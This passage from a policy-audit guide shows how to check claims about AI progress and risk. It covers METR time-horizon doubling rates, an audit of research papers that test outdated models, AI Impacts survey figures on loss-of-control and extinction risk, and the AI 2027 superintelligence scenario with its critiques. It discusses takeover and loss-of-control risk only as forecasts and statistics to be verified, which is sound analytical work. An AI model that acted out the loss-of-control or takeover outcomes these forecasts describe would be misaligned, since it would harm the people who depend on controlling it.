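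The private-task results in the table above show that a few tasks can change a horizon estimate substantially. Without the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced nearly all of this nearly five-hour difference to RE-Bench, a group of five machine learning problems. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at two of these problems, where the previous model had passed 0% and 25%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR regards the scores as legitimate.

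Critics make the same complaint more strongly. The Decoder reported that METR's test "only covers 14 samples". The whole suite had about 170 tasks at the time, so 14 can't be the total, but it may be the number of tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for Claude Opus 4.5. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. He concludes that the results show almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus accepts the graph for the sake of argument but calls 50% success a low bar and points out that the graph covers only software.

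METR concedes much of this but argues that the growth rate is far more reliable than any single horizon. If its human testers were all twice as slow as real experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time wouldn't change. Only errors that get worse as tasks get longer can distort the trend. The tasks in the suite differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even those errors would have a limited effect over six years of data. However, Tom Cunningham, also of METR, has pointed out that most of the longest tasks lack human completion times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

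Witkin's objection about realism is a reason not to apply the number to whole occupations, but it doesn't show that the trend on METR's own tasks is wrong. A policy document can rely on the long-run trend with some confidence and on the recent acceleration with less. If it gives a single model's horizon, it should include the confidence interval.

### Seven months and 3.6 months

In March 2025 METR reported that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The two figures sound fairly close, but the growth they imply is very different:

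| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4.3 months | 6.9 times | 48 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 102 times |

The middle row is METR's estimate from January 2026 for models released since 2023. In the same update, METR combined its new results with its old ones for the earliest models and got a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, the same as before. So doubling times of seven months and 4.3 months were both correct at the same time, because they cover different periods.

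A writer can keep the older figure accurate by using the past tense and giving the dates, as in "Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025." The present-tense version, "Time horizons are doubling every seven months," was a fair summary in March 2025, but by the end of 2026 it understated two years of growth by a factor of about nine.

Applying the newest rate to every period would be just as risky. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. Over those 20 months, doubling every seven months would have given about 7 hours, and doubling every 3.6 months about 47. The actual growth works out to one doubling every 4.2 months, but METR measured the 27 hours on new, harder tasks, so the two measurements aren't strictly comparable.

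Nobody knows how long the faster rate will last. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, already put growth at about 10 times a year. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning, a training method behind some of the improvement, took up more of developers' computing budgets. METR's November figure is also equivalent to 10 times a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the measured acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and may not extend to other work.

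Cotra's forecast shows how quickly an expert's estimate can become outdated. In January 2026, her median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Seven weeks later, with Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she called her software forecasts much too conservative. But in November METR reported 27 hours, close to her original guess, though here too the tasks had changed. A document that cited either of her statements would need to give the date of that statement.

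### Checking three restatements

On 25 February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. This claim fails on quantity, the first of the tests for economic claims, because METR measured the length of software tasks, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't twice as good in any general sense. A METR researcher warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because the remaining failures may take more human effort to fix. The verdict is "not supported". The claim was also out of date, since METR had published a 4.3-month doubling time a month earlier.

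Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original plot showed task lengths doubling every four months. According to METR's text, the original figure was about seven months, and the four-month figure came later. The article summarises one in MIT Technology Review, so an auditor would have to read both to find out which article introduced the error.

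Some readers went further and took the original study as confirmation that AI that could replace most workers would arrive within five years. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objects that the study contains very little about such systems and, if anything, is evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The five-year claim is also "not supported" because it adds assumptions about jobs that METR didn't test.

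METR revises its page every few weeks, so a time horizon in the International AI Safety Report, or any other annual publication, may also be well out of date by the time an official quotes it, even if it was right when the report was written. As with the IMF's productivity estimates, the official can follow the reference back to METR and look for a newer measurement.

### Tests and real work

Some AI companies now publish success rates for work their own staff needed done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures would put the 50% horizon for research inside OpenAI at around two or three hours, roughly a tenth of the 27 hours METR found for public models.

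Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar comparison at 80% success and finds a much larger gap. He puts the horizon for real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times too long, respectively. However, both sides of his comparison are partly estimated. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and he inferred the METR-style horizons from general capability scores, not from METR's tests.

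Part of the gap probably arises because METR's testers were new to each task. Naam notes that somebody who already knows the subject might be up to 10 times faster, so a job that METR would list at ten hours could take an OpenAI researcher one hour. The rest presumably comes from the work itself, since colleagues give vague instructions and no program grades the result.

This limits the use of METR's measurement but doesn't make it wrong. A policy document about how fast AI is improving can cite METR, and one about how much work AI can take over should look for figures from workplaces. Workplace figures also need their conditions stated. OpenAI's overall rates cover a range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code, and OpenAI both develops the agents and is an unusually expert user of them.

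### Research on outdated models

METR tests new models and describes how it tested them. Most published research on what AI can do is less careful, according to *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026). *Frontier Lag* audited papers that test large language models on practical work in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. It examined how far the models in these papers were behind the best ones available, and whether readers could tell.

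The two researchers searched OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, and found 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 whose titles or abstracts mentioned language models. A language model read each title and abstract and kept 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model and reported a numerical result. To check the model's work, the researchers coded a sample themselves and compared the answers. They had registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

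The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150. Each paper's gap is the ECI score of the best model available to the public at the time minus that of the highest-scoring model the paper tested. The median gap was 10.45 points. By comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released about nine months apart, differ by 7.9. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. If that holds, the best model available could handle software tasks about four times as long as the model in the median paper could.

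The headline median gap of 10.45 points depends on an assumption that people citing it will probably leave out. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text state when the researchers ran their tests. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that give a date and whose model has an ECI score, the gap is 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure. Researchers who report the date may also be more likely to use a current model, so 3.52 could be too low for the literature as a whole. The gap is positive under every assumption, but its size is quite uncertain.

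The audit counts GPT-3.5 or an older model as the best one tested in 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, but only 174 of those 810 name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the rest mention only "ChatGPT", which the audit assumes is GPT-3.5 when no version is given.

An estimated 52.5% of abstracts (confidence interval 47.3 to 57.9%) state their conclusion about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested. The odds of such a general conclusion rose by about 23% with each publication year. Some models have a reasoning mode, which lets them work through a problem before answering. Of the abstracts about these models, 2.2% report whether the mode was on. The share in full texts is 21.2%, so even someone who reads the whole paper usually can't find out. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that can use tools report whether the model had any. Only 36 of the 3,052 papers report every setting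 that applied.

Gringras and Salahshoor caution that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They didn't repeat any of the experiments with better models, so they can't tell how many conclusions would change. A paper on GPT-4 may be entirely right about GPT-4, and a newer model might fail in the same way.

They propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI, which they want journals to enforce and funders to require. It covers details such as the exact model version, the test date, the reasoning mode, the tools and scaffold, the prompts, and the sampling settings, which control how much a model's answers vary. They also built a website where anyone can enter a paper's identifier and get its audit record. An auditor of a policy document can use the same checklist on any capability claim, writing "not reported" where the source omits a detail. A source with several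 such entries can still support a statement about what its researchers observed, but it can hardly support one about what AI can do.

### Claims that AI cannot do something

A statement that AI can't do something needs the same check as a statement that it can, though officials sometimes treat it as the cautious one and check it less. Its date matters even more, because a failure may last only until the next release, while later models can usually pass a test that an earlier model passed.

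Gringras and Salahshoor give a made-up but realistic example. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, on medical diagnosis without reasoning, tools or web search. Every number in their paper may be correct, but they conclude in the abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A doctor or a health ministry could then reasonably conclude that no AI system is good enough to diagnose patients, although nobody has tested a good one.

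The settings alone can turn a pass into a fail. Gringras and Salahshoor start from the 80.8% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. They apply nine downgrades, such as an older model, no reasoning and no tools, and end up at 9.9%. That figure is a rough calculation, not an experimental result. Only three of the nine steps come from direct comparisons on the test, and those three also involve a change of model, so they don't isolate the effect of a setting. But it is plausible that the downgrades lower the score, and their effects compound, so nine steps that each keep 90% of the performance would leave only 39%.

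Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that papers with negative conclusions rely on older models than other papers do. Negative papers had a gap 0.29 points smaller than positive ones, with a confidence interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. An auditor therefore has no reason to assume that sceptical papers use worse models, and should check which model any paper used, when, with what settings, and whether a better one was available, regardless of the paper's conclusion.

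A government might well want to cite a negative result in METR's November update. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A policy document could accurately state that the models METR tested in 2026 produced no evaluations its researchers would use. The claim "AI cannot design safety tests" would be "not supported", because it covers every model, every way of asking and every future year.

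## How are survey-based probabilities of AI catastrophe checked?

Many published probabilities of an AI catastrophe come from surveys of AI researchers, because nobody can measure the risk by running a model on tasks and counting the passes, as METR does to estimate capabilities. The best-known example is the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction.

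### Where "half of AI researchers" comes from

The claim spread in early 2023. According to the website of Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, half of AI researchers believed there was "a 10% or greater chance that humans will go extinct" because they fail to control AI. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in Time about a survey in which half of researchers "give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction". In the New York Times, the historian Yuval Noah Harari attributed the answers to over 700 top academics. Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* traced all three statements to one survey.

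The first source is AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two large machine learning conferences in 2021, and 738 responded. Three of the questions could be behind the claim:

| 2022 question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: how likely is an "extremely bad" long-run impact, such as extinction, if machines come to outperform humans at every task? | 559 | 5% | 48% |
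| Extinction: how likely are AI advances to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 149 | 5% | Less than half |
| Loss of control: how likely is human inability to control AI to cause the same? | 162 | 10% | 50% |

"Less than half" follows from the median. If the middle one of 149 answers is 5%, at least 75 people gave 5% or less, so at most 74 gave 10% or more.

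The exact half therefore comes from the loss-of-control question, where Sundin counted 81 people out of 162. Each wording of the claim needs its own verdict:

| Wording | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Half of those asked saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment through loss of control | Supported | Matches the loss-of-control question |
| Nearly half saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome | Supported but missing a qualification | Omits the assumption about machines outperforming humans |
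| Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction | Not supported | No question covered extinction alone |
| Over 700 academics answered the question | Contradicted | 162 people answered it |
| 5% of researchers expect AI to cause extinction | Contradicted | 5% is the median probability, not a share of people |

In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, AI Impacts warns against the last mistake, because a few pessimists among many unworried people would be much less alarming than the survey's actual finding.

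The missing words about disempowerment matter because they make the survey question broader than extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains that she wanted to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. She says nobody knows how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and that the fraction may be low because some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments. An earlier study asked only about extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. The comparison is loose because the studies surveyed different people and the 2100 deadline excludes later risks.

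### Did only 4% respond?

The survey's response rate was 17%, as 738 of the 4,271 people contacted responded. Sundin gets 4% by dividing the 162 answers to this question by 4,271, but most of the 738 never saw the question, because AI Impacts showed each respondent a random selection of questions to keep the survey short. Random selection doesn't bias the result, but it makes it less precise. With 162 answers, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, before allowing for any difference between people who respond and people who don't.

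Dropping out is a separate problem. AI Impacts replies that 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it. That reply is much weaker for the 2022 survey, the source of the famous claim, because only 73% finished. In 2022, 179 of the 738 respondents didn't answer the outcome question, which was meant for everybody. The share giving at least 10% was 48% among those who answered, but it would fall to 36% if all 179 had given less than 10% and rise to 61% if all had given at least that much. Neither extreme is likely.

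### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 people responded. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction:

| 2023 question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
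| Outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

A document can fairly cite any of these shares if it describes the survey question. Presenting 51% as researchers' view of AI risk in general would mean reporting only the top of a range, as news outlets did with the 12% figure for American data centres.

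Loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet it had the higher median in both years. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) suggested that this might just be because different people answered each question and the middle answer was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. AI Impacts also suggested that people may find a specific story easier to believe than a general one. The larger 2023 samples fit Grace's explanation fairly well. The gap between the shares of 47% and 51% is small enough to be chance, but the medians make one risk look twice as large because people answer in round numbers.

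The paper's abstract describes the shares as people who gave "at least" 10%, but a later section uses "greater than" 10%. For the loss-of-control question, "at least" must be correct, because the median answer was exactly 10% and would have been higher if 51% had answered more than 10%. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* repeats "greater than" and wrongly calls the 5% median a mean. The mean answer to the extinction question was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers, which raise a mean much more than a median.

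### 2047 or 2116?

The same survey shows how much wording can change a forecast. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The first group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047, and the second group's in 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the two dates should be close.

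Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of the difficulties of automation. The format of the question also affected the forecasts for tasks. People who gave a probability for each of several fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, while people who gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

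The 2047 forecast is the year in which an average of probability curves reaches 50%, although news reports often call it the median researcher's prediction. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the survey team fitted a curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. The claim "Researchers expect AI to automate all jobs by 2047" contradicts the survey, because the forecast for jobs was 2116 and both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

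### Who answered, and did they mean it?

Critics doubt that the respondents represent AI researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought many had an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation and suspects that junior people with less email are more likely to reply.

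AI Impacts answers that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that it paid people to respond, and that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey this large. Its best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so enthusiasts for the subject can't be producing that result. Grace and colleagues also found that seniority made little difference, contrary to Mitchell's suspicion. But AI Impacts can't rule out that people like Dietterich, who see the subject as a distraction, stay away. It asked non-respondents for their reasons, but only 12 replied, two of whom wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

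Dietterich objected to the wording because respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. The outcome question, which produced the 38%, does require that assumption, but the three extinction questions don't, and they produced higher shares. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the questions don't specify how extinction would happen. The loss-of-control question does name a cause, though only in a few words.

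It's harder to know whether the answers are stable beliefs. In a study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that someone who means 0.0001% would probably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the same person would give the same answer next month. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* raises the related puzzle that researchers don't talk in public as if half of them saw a 10% chance of their work ending in catastrophe.

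The respondents are more consistent as a group. The median answer to the outcome question was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. AI Impacts itself regards the numbers as rough estimates and doesn't recommend acting on the exact figures. A policy document can therefore cite them as evidence that many AI researchers take the risk seriously, but not as a measurement of the risk.

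### The survey behind "only 3%"

A newer survey seems to show the opposite. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risk. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation, while existential risk was at 3.4%. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the same team answers, "Our survey suggests not".

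The newer survey does not support that headline. Its respondents were not asked for a probability, so their answers do not contradict AI Impacts. Somebody can see a 10% chance of extinction and still name misinformation as their main worry, because it is already happening. The 2023 respondents seem to have thought this way. When Grace and colleagues showed them 11 worrying scenarios, 86% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario, though many people in the same survey gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 10% chance.

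The 3% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%) and for disempowerment (1.0%), which AI Impacts would partly count as the same risk. Some answers belong to more than one category, so the total for the three is at most 8.4%. This is still a small minority, which supports the claim that "few researchers name existential risk as their main worry".

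The paper came out in March 2026, but the researchers it surveyed answered in June and July 2024. Its response rate also depends on who is counted. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts reports 4%, which counts only the responses used in the analysis, and compares that with 15% for its own survey. Counting everyone who reached the end gives about 5% for the O'Donovan survey and 14% for the AI Impacts survey.

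### Newer expert panels

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Stating only that "experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe" would therefore omit the condition that progress is rapid. The institute's summary that rapid progress raises the risk "roughly 5x" holds for 2050 and 2100, but the estimates for 2030 are 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress, a more than twelvefold difference.

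The definition of a catastrophe can matter even more. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years for 18 of 24 types of risk. It defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a severe intangible harm such as the collapse of privacy. The money threshold is only about five times the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2025. MIT's figures are also means, which tend to be higher than medians for questions like these, so they aren't comparable with the institute's.

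Panel organisers can misdescribe their own questions. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal found that the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to predict how many panel members would later judge that AI had progressed rapidly, but reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording but said its main findings were unaffected. An auditor should therefore read the questionnaire as well as the report.

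### Two claims from the House of Lords

On 29 January 2026, the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, according to Parallel Parliament. *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, lovkush's account of the debate, includes the claim that in a 2022 survey "a majority assigned at least a 10% chance" to such an AI causing an outcome as bad as human extinction. "As bad as" sensibly leaves room for disempowerment, but "a majority" is incorrect because the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance was 48% for the outcome question and less than half for the extinction question.

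For the loss-of-control question, whether there was a majority may depend on one person's answer. Sundin counts 81 out of 162, exactly half. But AI Impacts reports a median of 10%, and with 162 answers the median is the average of the 81st and 82nd. If both were 10%, at least 82 people (50.6%) gave 10% or more. An auditor could settle this by counting the anonymised answers, which AI Impacts has published. Since the claim doesn't specify a question and the results for two of the three contradict it, the verdict is "contradicted", though "about half" would have passed with a qualification. The 2023 results were also available by then, with a lower share of 38% for the outcome question.

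A peer told the Lords that the head of Anthropic puts "the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%", as Parallel Parliament records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives Dario Amodei's wording as "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That could include disasters that most people survive, so this wording doesn't support the peer's version. Other individuals' estimates also differ in the outcome they cover. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, so averaging his figure with Amodei's would mix two outcomes.

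*An International Agreement* also shows that a careful citation can fit into one sentence. It attributes the 38% to respondents at top AI conferences in a 2023 survey and keeps the 10% threshold, the words "extremely bad" and the assumption about machines outperforming humans.

### What to record

For any survey figure, an auditor should record six items, shown here for three of the questions above:

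| Item | AI Impacts, loss of control | Grace and colleagues, extinction | O'Donovan and colleagues, main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Authors at two AI conferences | Authors at six AI publication venues | Authors of AI papers on a preprint server |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% | 7.6% started, 4.3% used |
| Answers to this question | 162 | 1,321 | 3,718 |
| Wording to copy out in full | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | "future AI advances" | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
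| Median or share | Median 10%; half gave at least 10% | Median 5%; 47% gave at least 10% | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Year of the answers | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |

Who is surveyed can change the result more than anything else in the table. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a Harvard event asked their audience nearly the same extinction question, the median answer was around 50%, compared with the researchers' 5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the risk, so describing them as "people surveyed at Harvard" would be accurate but very misleading.

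## How can the audit be adapted to scenario forecasts of AI?

Surveys ask people whether or when something will happen, while scenario forecasts also describe how, using a story, a model or both. The seven tests for economic claims still apply, but AI scenarios lack much of the documentation that makes climate and energy scenarios easy to check, and are revised much more often.

### How AI scenarios differ from climate scenarios

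AI forecasting has no equivalent of the public database where anyone can look up the assumptions behind an IPCC scenario. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They found most of the literature on blogs, discussion forums and forecasting websites, where authors can change a page after it has been cited. They also found little independent checking of influential models, and recommended the kind of adversarial scrutiny that climate models get. No forecaster has a track record of predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, because the predictions can't be scored until it arrives.

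AGI doesn't have an agreed definition either, and Sarma and colleagues list eight related ones. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work" without specifying what counts as "most". Under another definition, based on ten areas of human cognition, GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects instead of its abilities, and forecasters often take it to mean a tenfold acceleration in economic growth.

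Forecasters also use "arrival" to mean different stages. A capability may first exist inside one company, then spread into widely used products, and only later change the economy. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

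The dates in AI forecasts change quickly. In 2020, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected AGI in about 2070, but by early 2026 they expected it in about 2033. An official who cites a two-year-old AI forecast may be citing one its authors have since abandoned, whereas the climate scenario RCP8.5 stayed in common use for more than a decade.

The RAND review needs auditing too. In one chapter, Sarma and colleagues describe the 2023 survey of AI researchers as asking when machines could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an older survey. The 2023 question was about machines outperforming people at every task, as the review's summary correctly says. The 2023 survey's forecast for automating all jobs was 69 years later than its forecast for all tasks. The summary attributes this gap to the fact that automating all jobs "requires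 not just capability but also economic deployment", but the survey question was only about feasibility. A policy document that relied on the review would repeat this wrong explanation.

Language models wrote most of the review's text, and the researchers report removing wrong and invented citations from the drafts. Every coauthor then checked every reference. This kind of check catches nonexistent papers more easily than poor descriptions of real ones.

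### AI 2027's story and its model

AI 2027 is the best-known scenario of this kind. The AI Futures Project, a small team of forecasters, published it in April 2025. It describes month by month how an American company uses AI to automate its research and, around the end of 2027, reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. The story then splits into two endings, depending on whether the company slows down.

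The team also published a model to explain why 2027 was plausible. It forecasts when the leading AI company will internally develop a "superhuman coder", rather than superintelligence. The team's later *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defines this as a system that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Even careful readers paraphrase this definition loosely. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) describes an AI that does the job of an AI researcher 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. A researcher's job includes more than coding, so an auditor should copy the forecasters' own definition.

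The forecasters used two methods to estimate when AI would become a superhuman coder. The first extends METR's trend in time horizons until they are long enough for such a coder. The second estimates when AI will reach the top of RE-Bench, the group of machine learning problems that also affected METR's estimates, and adds the time needed to get from there to real work at an AI company. A citation of "the AI 2027 model" should specify the method and whose parameters it used, because the model's two main authors chose different ones.

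The story and the model also report different points on a probability distribution. According to a footnote on the front page of AI 2027, quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the authors' median date for AGI is "somewhat longer" than the story's, and the story is "something like our mode". The mode is the most likely date, while the median is the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived.

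Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities:

| Year | Chance that it happens that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | |

A forecaster's most likely year for an event can be 2027 even when the median is in 2029 and the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of 2027. AI forecasts often have this shape, because an event can't happen much earlier than expected but can happen decades later. A scenario needs a single date for each event, and the most likely date is a reasonable choice, but readers will tend to take it as the date the forecaster expects.

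The timing of AI 2027's publication widened the gap. One author later recalled that it had been "too late to rewrite the whole thing to happen a year later", so the team published the story as it was.

### Steady or accelerating growth?

titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and physicist, had several objections to the model, but the most important was to its growth curve. If time horizons double at regular intervals, growth is exponential. The forecasters gave a 45% weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

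A simplified example shows how much this matters. Start with a time horizon of one hour and a first doubling that takes six months. On the steady curve, every later doubling also takes six months. On the accelerating curve, each takes 10% less time than the last, so the total time for n doublings is:

months = 6 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9)

| Time horizon | Doublings | Steady growth | Accelerating growth |
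|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 3 | 18 months | 16 months |
| 1,024 hours, about half a working year | 10 | 60 months | 39 months |
| About 1 million hours, or 500 working years | 20 | 120 months | 53 months |
| Infinite | Infinite | Never | 60 months |

After three doublings, the curves are less than two months apart, a gap too small to detect in data as noisy as METR's. After five years, one curve has reached half a working year and the other infinity. titotal argued that many different curves fit the historical data, and the forecasters agreed.

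They still defended the accelerating curve with two arguments. The first is that an AI much more capable than people would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, and a horizon can only become infinite in a finite time if the doublings speed up. The second is that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks depends more on general skills, such as planning, than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks does. Once an AI has those skills, they should help with long tasks of every kind, so later doublings should be easier.

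The argument from infinity depends on measuring a task by how long people need for it. The forecasters point out that under their definition, an AI with an infinite time horizon only has to do everything that people can do. An infinite horizon seems absurd if the horizon is taken as a measure of difficulty, because there will always be harder tasks. The forecasters also require the AI to be about as fast as a person and to use no more than a proportionate share of computing power. METR has neither requirement, so the two time horizons aren't quite the same quantity, even though the forecasters' model starts from METR's data.

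Both arguments are reasonable, and they make it likely that growth will speed up at some point if AI becomes that capable. The model also needs the speed-up to come before 2027 and to be a particular size per doubling, and the arguments don't show that either is likely. Opinions about the weight still differ widely. The forecasters now think that 45% was too low, while *The practical value of flawed models*, which praises titotal's critique, describes earlier experiments with the model's code that set the weight to about zero. An auditor can't settle this, but can record that the date depends on it.

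### What the corrections changed

titotal also ran the model backwards, a test called backcasting, to see whether it would have reproduced the past. It fitted the recorded time horizons poorly, and it implied an implausible history of how much AI had sped up AI research. The forecasters traced most of this to a bug in their code. With the bug fixed, the accelerating curve fits the past much better and the steady one fits it worse. They admit that the good fit was luck, because they had not run the test before publishing.

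The forecasters had offered to pay for criticism, and they gave $500 each to titotal and to another critic, Peter Johnson. The table shows the total effect of the corrections on the first method, using the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors:

| | April 2025 | After the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for a superhuman coder | August 2027 | November 2029 |
| Chance of one by the end of 2027 | About 55% | About 30% |

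The median moved by 27 months, and fixing the single bug accounted for nine of them. titotal called the model "bad" in the title of the critique. The forecasters disagreed, saying that corrections of this size are normal in a young field and that 30% is still a substantial probability. They have a point that 2027 deserves attention, but a document should not cite the original date, because the correction changed "more likely than not" to "less likely than not".

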